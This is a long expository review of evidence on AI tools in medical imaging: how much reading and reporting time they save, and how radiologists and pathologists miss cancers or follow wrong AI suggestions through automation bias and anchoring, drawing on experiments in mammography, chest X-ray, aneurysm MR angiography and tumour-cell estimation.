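Software can speed up measurement without affecting the search. The clearest figures come from outlining organs and tumours, which doctors do to plan radiation therapy. In three studies collected by Wenderott and colleagues, doctors who corrected an AI outline took 30 to 51% less time than those who drew their own. In one of these studies, the median time fell from 40 minutes to 28. These savings are much larger than any from marks because drawing by hand is slow, but radiologists reading ordinary scans do little outlining.

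*Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)* describes software that measured the root of the aorta, the body's main artery, 100 times faster than expert cardiologists. The doctor's work speeds up by less than that, because someone still has to check the measurement.

Drafted reports could save writing time on almost every examination. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues tested them in daily practice at a group of 12 American hospitals (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). The AI drafted a report from each X-ray, and radiologists could open the draft and edit it. They averaged 160 seconds per report on 11,980 X-rays with a draft, down from 189 seconds on the same number before they had the tool. The 29-second saving had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Radiologists in the same departments who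 did not use the drafts showed no clear change in speed over the period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the saving.

Huang and colleagues did not measure looking and writing separately, so the 29 seconds saved could come from either. The radiologists' changes typically amounted to 31% of the words in the draft for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts. If the saving came mainly from typing or dictating fewer words, it should have been smaller for the other body parts. The researchers found no evidence of a difference, but their margin of error was so wide that they could easily have missed one.

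Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, came closer to timing the writing alone. Their software suggested the next words while the radiologist typed, and they measured the time from the first keystroke to the last. Three radiologists reported on 50 chest X-rays with and without suggestions. The average time fell from 114 seconds to 105, but the difference was not statistically significant. One radiologist's time fell from 72 seconds to 52 and another's from 143 to 127, while the third's rose from 134 to 147. The third accepted 41% of the suggestions, and the other two accepted about two-thirds.

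Pellegrini and colleagues also found a time saving of 18% on the reports that had taken longest to write unaided, and took this as a sign that the tool helps with complex cases. Part of that saving would have appeared without AI, because a report that took unusually long on one occasion, perhaps due to an interruption, will tend to take less time on another. The reports that had been quick to write unaided took 13% longer with AI, which fits this explanation. Even keystroke timing doesn't isolate writing completely, since radiologists look back at the X-ray between sentences.

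In the Aachen eye-tracking experiment, having the AI fill in the form saved 12 seconds per X-ray. About 3 of those seconds came from less time looking at the image and 9 from less time on the rest of the task, although the drop in looking time was too small to rule out chance. Switching from free text to an empty form had saved far more, so a department that wants faster reports might get most of the benefit from a good form without AI.

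### Why the measured savings disagree

Wenderott and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of AI in everyday medical imaging, excluding laboratory experiments. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported that doctors were faster with AI, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The reviewers could pool reading times from only four CT studies. On average, reading was 0.6 standard deviations faster with AI, but the plausible range ran from 2 standard deviations faster to 0.8 slower. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or possible conflict of interest, and 17 didn't explain how they had obtained their times.

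Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers timed. Without AI, radiologists averaged 15 seconds on a chest X-ray in Yongin and 189 seconds on an X-ray of any body part in Huang's hospitals. The mix of body parts explains little of the gap, because chest X-rays in Huang's hospitals took only about 33 seconds less than other X-rays. The longer time probably includes more of the report writing. If AI saved two seconds of looking at the image, that would cut the Yongin time by about 13% but the time in Huang's hospitals by only about 1%, which would be hard to detect.

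Studies of brain haemorrhage software often measure how long the patient waits. In a study by O'Neill and colleagues, included in Wenderott's review, scans with a suspected bleed waited 12 minutes instead of almost 16 because the AI had moved them up the worklist. The radiologists' reading time for those scans went from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes 14 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI may therefore have helped these patients without saving the radiologists any time. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports a gap of about 59 minutes between the AI's interpretation time and the radiologists'. This compares a program working alone with doctors working alone, so it doesn't measure how much time a doctor saves by checking the program's output.

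Reading time rises with the number of marks, as the formula predicts. In an experiment from Nottingham, it rose from 25 to 34 seconds as the marks increased. When most patients are healthy, the AI will label most scans normal, and radiologists can save a little time on each. A review of 21 studies, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026), found that savings were concentrated in normal examinations. But when few patients are ill, most of the marks will also be false, and radiologists gain little from checking them.

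Whether AI saves time overall is hard to predict. Shin and colleagues describe an earlier study of health check-ups in which the median time to read a chest X-ray rose from 14 seconds to 19 with the same software, and radiologists slowed down on the normal images. Shin's team attributes the difference from their own result to the earlier study's healthier population and to different software versions.

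Laboratory studies often leave out the earlier images that radiologists would normally compare with the new ones. In Yongin, having an earlier X-ray lengthened the reading by about two seconds but did not clearly change how much time AI saved. The effect could be larger for CT, where the radiologist may have to find and remeasure several old nodules. Software that only marks the new scan would not reduce that work.

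The time saved also varies between readers and between studies. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), the median reading time for six readers fell from 6 seconds to 3, but two of them did not speed up. The mean fell much further, from 28 seconds to 9.5, because it is sensitive to a few very slow readings. For prostate cancer, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists results ranging from a decrease in reporting time (170 seconds to 66) to an increase (4.0 minutes to 4.7), and notes that the studies defined reporting time inconsistently.

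Radiologists may also need time to get used to the software. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analysed 185,044 CT reports from the two Beijing hospitals where junior radiologists draft reports with AI help. They measured the time from loading the images to submitting the draft. To allow for other changes at the hospitals, they compared chest CTs with scans of other body parts, which the software didn't analyse. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, drafting took 2.7 minutes less by the second year than expected from this comparison. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, which had only one year of data, it took 0.9 minutes longer than expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

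The researchers calculated an increase of 0.86 minutes across both hospitals, but they warn against relying on it because the hospitals introduced the software at different times. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest CT reports before the launch and 75% after it, so the combined figure partly reflects differences between the hospitals.

### What radiologists do with the saved time

There is little evidence on whether hospitals let radiologists spend the saved time on difficult scans or give them more scans to read. In Yongin, reading time rose more steeply with the AI's abnormality score when radiologists could see that score. They seem to have moved some of their attention from X-rays the AI rated normal to those it rated most suspicious. They did not read more X-rays in the AI months (9,109, compared with 9,571 in the others), but the hospital set how many each radiologist had to read, so this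 doesn't show what they would have chosen. They also had little time to reuse, since saving 1.5 seconds on each of 9,109 X-rays comes to about 20 minutes per radiologist over two months.

Huang and colleagues calculated that AI-drafted reports would reduce the work in their study from roughly 79 radiologist shifts to 67. This assumes savings of about half a minute at a time add up to whole shifts, and they leave open whether productivity rises in the long run. They found no sign that radiologists had used the saved time to write better reports. The radiologists' colleagues, who reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, rated both kinds about equally accurate. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones written without AI.

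Time also doesn't fully measure effort. Both radiologists in the whole-body MR study reported slightly less stress with the overlay, even though they took longer. Wenderott and colleagues wanted to cover workload in their review, but only three of the 48 studies calculated how much work the AI had saved, and none measured mental effort.

The saving at Beijing Anzhen Hospital would add up to nearly an hour for a junior radiologist who drafts 20 chest CT reports. Liu and colleagues timed only the drafting, so it is unknown whether the juniors used the saved time to draft more reports, or whether their seniors had more to correct.

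## What happens when the AI misses something?

AI misses are too rare in ordinary screening to study easily, so researchers collect mammograms with cancers that the software failed to mark and mix them with others. They then compare how many of those cancers readers find with and without the AI output.

### Ten readers in Nottingham

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and six weeks later with software from Lunit. The software scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

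Of the 60 women, 40 had cancer. The software had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had also put a false mark on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women. It was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in practice.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. That is equivalent to finding ten of the cancers in the first round, without AI, and five or six in the second, with it. These cancers were difficult, but experienced readers had found most of them without help.

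On the 14 healthy mammograms with a false mark, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This is surprising, because a false mark would normally make a reader more likely to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three false marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, since even a score of 35% means the software rated the spot as not very suspicious.

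Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes from the higher specificity that the readers were suitably sceptical of the AI's false marks. The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone. With AI, they recalled 39% of the women whose cancers it had missed, compared with 71% without it, and 61% of the healthy women with false marks, compared with 79%. The drop was larger for the missed cancers, so a general reluctance to recall may not fully explain the results.

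Readers' eye movements changed much less. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On healthy mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports that the shorter fixations occurred on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them on the mammograms with false marks.

Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less hard and so failed to detect cancers. However, the rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of these cancers that readers found fell by nearly half. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided not to recall the women. We can't tell from an average over the whole image, because it doesn't show how long each reader looked at the cancer itself.

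### How a careful reader can drift towards the AI

A larger experiment at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm shows how readers can miss cancers without searching less carefully. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used screening mammograms of 758 women, taken between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the mammogram. Three radiologists shared the double reading, including the joint discussion of any examination that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with AI marks and scores on the screen.

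The researchers tested an earlier Lunit product, Insight MMG, and counted a score of 40 or more as positive. Researchers in a previous study had chosen that threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
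| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. Radiologists don't always make the same decision when they read an image twice, so some of the 39 losses and 16 gains would probably have happened anyway. But in individual readings, they withdrew 168 of the flags they had raised without AI and added only 6, which is hard to explain by inconsistency alone.

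The radiologists' sensitivity fell about halfway to the AI's, and their specificity rose about two-thirds of the way to the AI's.

This could happen without a lapse of attention. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint irregularity on a mammogram. She knows from experience that 20 of every 100 women with a mammogram like this have cancer, and she recalls any woman whose chance of cancer she puts above 10%. Without AI, she would recall all 100.

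Now she also sees the AI result. If the AI performs as it did in the Karolinska study, it misses 31% of cancers and correctly rates 96% of healthy women as negative. Among the 100 women, it would give a negative result to about 6 of the 20 with cancer and 77 of the 80 without. Women with a negative result therefore have a 6 in 83 chance of cancer, or about 7%. This is below her threshold, so she doesn't recall them.

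She has spared 77 healthy women further tests and missed 6 cancers. She saw the abnormality in all 6 cases, and her reasoning was sound, but she missed the cancers because she gave some weight to a result that is usually right.

The calculation assumes that the AI detects cancers that look faint to a radiologist at least as well as it detects others. If it doesn't, more than 6 of the 20 women with cancer would get a negative result, and that result should reassure the radiologist less. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence of this problem, reporting signs that older detection software and human readers tended to fail on the same cancers. If the AI does the same, a radiologist who knows only its overall accuracy could trust it too much on the hardest cases.

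Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe one type of automation bias in which radiologists shift towards the AI's balance of sensitivity and specificity. They distinguish this from a general increase in mistakes due to overreliance, and suggest that a screening programme could use the shift deliberately, for example to encourage radiologists to recall more women in a high-risk group and fewer in a low-risk one.

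Whether moving towards the AI's judgement raises or lowers radiologists' sensitivity depends on how sensitive they are without it. The study radiologists recalled many more women than the AI would have flagged, so they missed more cancers when they moved towards it. In the original screening, radiologists found fewer of the same cancers than the AI flagged on its own. If they had moved towards the AI, they would have found more cancers and recalled slightly more healthy women. The fall from 81% to 75% is therefore a poor prediction of the software's effect in ordinary screening.

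The radiologists may also have searched less. The average time for double reading, measured up to the decision on whether to flag the examination, fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 with it. However, they could have searched fully and decided sooner.

### Which cancers the readers gave up

The radiologists in the Karolinska study mostly changed their minds about doubtful cases. They rated each examination from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). Of the 168 flags they withdrew, 161 were on examinations they had rated 3 without AI, and only one was on an examination rated 5.

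They were most willing to give up architectural distortions and asymmetries, which are both subtle signs. In an architectural distortion, breast tissue appears pulled out of its normal pattern without a clear lump. An asymmetry is a patch of denser tissue with no match in the other breast. The table combines the figures for first and second readings, and the last column is calculated from the published percentages and counts.

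| Sign | Readings flagged without AI | Flags withdrawn with AI | Withdrawn flags that were cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural distortion | 202 | 46 (23%) | 10 |
| Asymmetry | 166 | 34 (20%) | 4 |
| Mass | 518 | 73 (14%) | 29 |
| Microcalcifications | 215 | 17 (8%) | 12 |

Most of the distortions and asymmetries for which the radiologists withdrew their flags were harmless. Masses were the most common type of cancer among the withdrawn flags, because the radiologists had flagged far more masses to begin with. They rarely withdrew a flag for microcalcifications, but when they did, the woman usually had cancer.

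Al-Bazzaz and colleagues state that mistaken changes were more common with the subtler signs, but the counts don't clearly support this. The share of flags that readers withdrew from a woman who had cancer was 5 to 6% for masses, microcalcifications and distortions, and lower for asymmetries. These figures are rough, because one mammogram can show several signs and the breakdown by number of signs accounts for only 65 of the 102 flags withdrawn in the second readings.

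The additional missed cancers were more often small. With AI, the radiologists found 119 invasive cancers (those that have grown into the surrounding tissue) of up to 15 mm instead of 134, and 128 larger ones instead of 134. Screening is mainly meant to catch small cancers, so the overall drop in sensitivity may understate the loss.

### The same problem with older software

Researchers had reported similar losses two decades earlier. The first widely used programs, called computer-aided detection or CAD, searched scanned mammograms for suspicious patterns and marked them. In an early evaluation, one of these programs, R2 ImageChecker, placed an average of two marks on each woman's set of images, and most of those marks had to be false.

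In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 mammograms with a CAD program's output. Thirty of the women had cancer, and in 20 of those cases the program had either placed no marks or marked only the wrong places.

All 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial, in which it missed only about 30% of the cancers. The researchers didn't want the readers to notice that it was now doing much worse, so they kept the number of correctly marked cancers about the same and added more cancers that it had missed.

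The readers found only 52% of the cancers on average, so few that Alberdi and colleagues wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see. They gave the same mammograms without marks to 19 other readers, who found significantly more. The difference was largest for the cancers the program had failed to mark.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. But 12 of the 20 readers who saw marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who read without them, so the unaided group did not have better formal qualifications.

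The readers were told to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, which were on a separate paper printout. This is close to second-reader use. If they followed the instructions, they missed cancers even after a full search, perhaps because they dismissed something they had seen when they found no mark for it. They may instead have glanced at the printout first, or searched less carefully because they knew it was there.

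Patient Care reported a similar result from another test of early detection software. Where the software had marked a visible mass, doctors found 82.7% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they read without its help and 83.1% when they read with it. Where it had not marked the mass, they found 37.4% without its help and 30.1% with it.

The earlier British trial, in which 50 readers each assessed 180 mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker, had found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed its data to see whether the average concealed gains for some readers and losses for others. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it unaided. For each reader, they measured the ability to tell cancers from healthy cases:

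discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used statistical models to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the marks.

The marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked. They lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points for the six best readers on the 15 harder cancers. That comes to about 32 correct decisions gained by the weaker readers and 13 lost by the best ones, which helps explain why the original trial found no clear effect.

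One possible explanation is that weaker readers would have missed many of the hard cancers anyway, so the best readers had more detections to lose. But the estimate for the best readers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also divided the readers into weaker and better groups after looking at the data. Some of the six best readers may have scored highest partly by luck. If so, they would probably have done worse on a second reading even without marks.

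Povyakalo and colleagues think this did not affect their results much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so the test doesn't rule the problem out.

More recent averages could also hide losses. In Hall (2025), *Mammography Study*, 12 readers assessed 150 mammograms, and their sensitivity did not differ with and without AI. The AI could have helped them find the cancers it marked but made them miss more of the others, so that the two effects cancelled out.

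### How far the results apply to practice

Readers in both the Nottingham and Karolinska experiments always saw the mammograms unaided first, so familiarity with the cases may have affected the second round. They might also have realised after the first round that they were recalling too many women.

In Nottingham, however, the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, according to the researchers' comments quoted by Hall. A general change between rounds should also have affected their gaze on mammograms the AI read correctly, although the AI's correct marks might have hidden the effect by drawing their attention.

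The older experiments also make it less likely that the order of the rounds explains the losses. In the British trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, the order was randomised for each reader, and Alberdi and colleagues used different readers for the two conditions. Both studies still showed losses on cancers that were hard to detect or unmarked.

The high share of cancers in the set is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The original Karolinska radiologists recalled only 2% of the healthy women in the sample, while the study radiologists recalled 33% when they read the same mammograms without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that the set contained many cancers and, without meaning to, became quicker to suspect one. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which could have reassured them about some of the healthy women.

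The AI threshold was not adjusted for the study's proportion of cancers. A score below 40 is more reassuring when fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer than when half do. The study radiologists did not know the proportion of cancers, so they could not work out how much less weight to give a negative result.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), another experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, argues that such a high share can make readers more vigilant and distort absolute error rates. It considers comparisons between ways of using AI more reliable, provided that the researchers assign those ways at random. The Nottingham and Karolinska experiments did not randomise the order of their rounds, so this argument supports their comparisons less well.

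The distortion could also work the other way. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate detection software reduced this effect and inaccurate software increased the share of missed cancers. In ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, a radiologist may therefore find fewer of the cancers the AI misses even when she reads without it, so there are fewer that using the AI could cause her to overlook. She also sees the AI proved wrong much less often than the Nottingham readers could have, so she has less reason to doubt it.

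The size of the effect is uncertain because one experiment had only ten readers and the other three. In the eye-tracking experiment on chest X-rays by Matsumoto's group, only one of the three radiologists found fewer unmarked nodules when there were boxes on the screen. The Karolinska first readers withdrew 21% of their flags, and the second reader withdrew 41%. The Nottingham readers had little experience of using AI, and more practice could make them either trust it more or get better at spotting its weaknesses.

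The effect on all cancers also depends on how many the AI misses. If it misses a share q of them, the overall change in sensitivity is

(1 − q) × gain on marked cancers − q × loss on missed cancers

In the Nottingham set, the AI missed 35% of cancers. With a loss of 32 percentage points in readers' detection of those cancers, their detection of the marked ones would have to rise by 17 points for them to find as many cancers overall. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers and the loss stayed the same, a rise of less than 4 points would be enough. A screening programme could therefore find more cancers overall while its radiologists overlooked some that they would have found unaided.

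Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set thresholds to minimize AI misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, since readers took longer over mammograms with more of them. These aims conflict, because lowering a program's threshold to catch more cancers also makes it mark more places. A lower threshold might also make the remaining misses more dangerous, because a radiologist has more reason to feel reassured by an unmarked image when the software marks almost anything suspicious. In Alberdi's experiment, R2 ImageChecker marked most of the healthy mammograms, yet readers still did worst on the cancers it left unmarked.

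How often the AI misses something can also change after a hospital starts using it. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser, head of female imaging at the Medical University of Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists might not notice if the AI's performance changed after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

### Findings the software does not look for

These experiments all involved cancers that the software was meant to detect. The enlarged lymph node in the invented chest CT of the former smoker is a different kind of problem, because even perfectly accurate nodule software would leave it unmarked.

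When cancer software gives a negative result, a radiologist has some reason to be less suspicious, because healthy women get that result more often than women with cancer. But when nodule-detection software marks nothing, her suspicion of a lymph node should not change, because the software doesn't mark lymph nodes, whether they are enlarged or normal.

This is easy to forget because an unmarked lymph node looks the same on the screen whether or not the software assessed it. A "normal" label can be even more misleading if it means only that the software found none of the abnormalities on its list.

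Software can also lack information about an abnormality that it does look for. The AI in the Karolinska study had no access to earlier mammograms, previous biopsies or symptoms, whereas the original screening radiologists knew about biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported. The AI's score therefore couldn't reflect that a woman had felt a lump or that a dense patch had grown since her last mammogram. A radiologist who dismisses such growth because the score is low is relying on software that didn't compare the two mammograms.

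None of these mammography experiments measured whether readers overlooked other findings. The size of that risk is still unclear from the eye-tracking studies, because AI marks narrowed readers' search in the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues but widened it in the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues.

A direct test would use scans with known findings that the software isn't designed to detect, such as a tumour deposit in the spine on a chest CT. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to read the scans with or without the software's nodule marks, then count how many in each group reported the deposit. They would also need to include some scans with a marked nodule and some without, because a radiologist who has already found one abnormality might stop searching too soon.

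## Why do trained readers accept a wrong AI answer?

Software can miss abnormalities, but it can also show a radiologist a specific wrong answer, such as a mark on a healthy blood vessel or a category that is too high. Two German experiments measured how radiologists respond to such answers.

### Wrong categories in Cologne

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The system was simulated, as Sánchez points out, so the researchers could decide when it would be wrong. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

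| | Inexperienced (11 readers) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |

The first two groups had been reading mammograms for an average of only 5 and 13 months, compared with nearly 11 years for the very experienced group, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

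A wrong category can change what happens to the patient. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that a BI-RADS category helps doctors decide on the next step but is not a diagnosis. A woman in category 2 usually returns to routine screening, one in category 3 has a follow-up after about six months, and one in category 4 or 5 usually has a biopsy. If a radiologist accepts a 2 for a mammogram that should be a 4, a possible cancer goes untested. The opposite mistake can send a healthy woman for a biopsy. Confusing 1 with 2 matters much less, because both lead to routine screening. The percentages in the table count all of these errors equally.

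The researchers used the first ten mammograms to build trust in the system. Software that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. A radiologist who judged all ten suggestions to be correct therefore had good reason to think the system was better than it was.

The inexperienced readers gave the AI a median of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and rated their own skill at 2 out of 10. Anyone who believes this has good reason to follow the AI when its answer differs from their own. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists who trust an AI system might stop thinking critically about its results. But a novice could also think hard about a mammogram and still follow a wrong suggestion because she trusts the software far more than her own judgement.

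The drop from 80% to 20% doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the readers never rated the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have got 50% right on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 30 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by the other 30.

Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer, so a study needs an unaided comparison to estimate how many shared errors come from following the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 57% of the simulated consultations where they could see its mistaken suggestion, and in 40% where the AI ran in the background and they couldn't see its suggestions. The difference was not statistically significant.

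### False marks in Munich

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) compared readings with and without AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and bleed, and MR angiography is an MR scan that shows blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 scans both ways, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the marks for one set of scans but not the other, so practice should not have favoured either method.

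Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, often on a harmless loop in a vessel, and the other ten had only correct marks. Kim and colleagues began by showing the readers five sample cases in which the AI was right, to build trust. They also told the readers to look at the AI marks first.

The readers rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how each group of three readers rated the places with false marks, with 30 ratings per group.

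| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI / with AI | 19 / 7 | 18 / 14 | 19 / 19 |
| Recommended a follow-up MR scan, without AI / with AI | 9 / 21 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers' changes were statistically significant. These readers were residents with a year or less of experience reading brain and nerve scans, while the very experienced readers were specialists in the field.

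The AI also helped the inexperienced readers most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in sensitivity across the nine readers, from 88% to 97%. Overall specificity stayed at 79%. The inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this could be due to chance.

The experiment did not test cases in which the AI missed an aneurysm, so the gain in sensitivity comes from scans on which the software had done well. Many readers assumed that its makers had designed it to be highly sensitive, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. This confidence may be misplaced, since Kim and colleagues cite earlier results in which the sensitivity of such software ranged from 67% to 100%. Some readers also said that having AI results promotes complacency, and that radiologists should deliberately check every section of artery anyway.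 Others followed the AI because they feared legal trouble if they ignored a mark.

False marks are likely to be much more common than correct ones in practice, because only about 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Kim and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, the software would then flag 18 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 who don't, so about one in ten of the people it flags would have one. The researchers give this figure as one in nine, but that is the ratio of people flagged correctly to people flagged falsely.

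If inexperienced readers responded to those 162 people as they did in the experiment, they would recommend about 65 more follow-up scans than without the AI. This estimate is rough because it comes from three readers and ten scans.

### Attention and reliable systems

Psychologists studied people's trust in automation, particularly in aviation, long before radiologists had AI. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. People become complacent when they monitor an automated system while other tasks compete for their attention. They can't attend fully to everything, and a system that is nearly always right seems to need the least attention.

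According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. The paper also cites reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine labels a case normal. This fits the reading times from Yongin, where radiologists sped up mainly on chest X-rays in which the AI had found nothing.

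Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals.

However, competing tasks can't explain the results from Cologne and Munich, where the readers had only the scans to think about. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers who also found automation bias in people doing a single task. One proposed explanation is that the automated answers were hard to check.

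### The effort of checking

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports an experiment in which clinicians, most of them nurses, judged AI recommendations for short written cases. On average they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a doubtful recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes earlier research in which medical professionals were especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they had little information to question them with.

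The false marks in Munich took less effort to check than the wrong categories in Cologne, which may help explain why very experienced readers resisted the marks but often followed the categories. To check a mark on an artery, a radiologist can follow the vessel through the neighbouring slices, or reconstruct it in three dimensions, and see that it is only a loop. A BI-RADS category sums up her whole assessment of the mammogram. If she would have given it a 3 and the software suggests a 4, she may find nothing in the image that shows which is right.

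The two experiments differed in other ways, though. The Munich experiment had only three very experienced readers, all specialists in the type of scan they were reading. Neither experiment measured how hard it was to check the AI's answers.

Difficulty recognising a finding can't be the only reason people follow wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which radiology residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient after seeing an AI estimate of the risk. When the estimate was wrong but they still chose the correct category, they changed the plan to match the AI in 19.4% of cases. They chose a wrong category with the correct plan in only 4.3%. The residents were apparently able to judge the image themselves but less willing to act on that judgement.

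### Anchoring

A suggestion can also influence a radiologist who doesn't accept it outright. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope.

They asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants did this unaided, then repeated it at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program, and about half of its results were highly accurate. Researchers often describe the effect of such advice with a weighted average:

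final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

A person who gives the AI's answer a weight of 0 ignores it, and one who gives it a weight of 1 adopts it. In the pathology experiment, participants gave their own earlier estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44.

Even this moderate pull can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample partly because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and one common method requires at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose a sample contains 20%, and the pathologist would have estimated this correctly on her own, but the AI gives 40%. She moves a little less than halfway towards the AI's figure and settles on 29%. She then wrongly concludes that the sample has enough tumour cells for the test, which may miss a mutation as a result.

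In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), the participants moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. In 29, a correct AI estimate brought them from the wrong side to the correct one. Their average error still fell from about 14 percentage points without AI to 12 with it. AI can therefore make people's estimates more accurate on average while causing more wrong decisions than it corrects.

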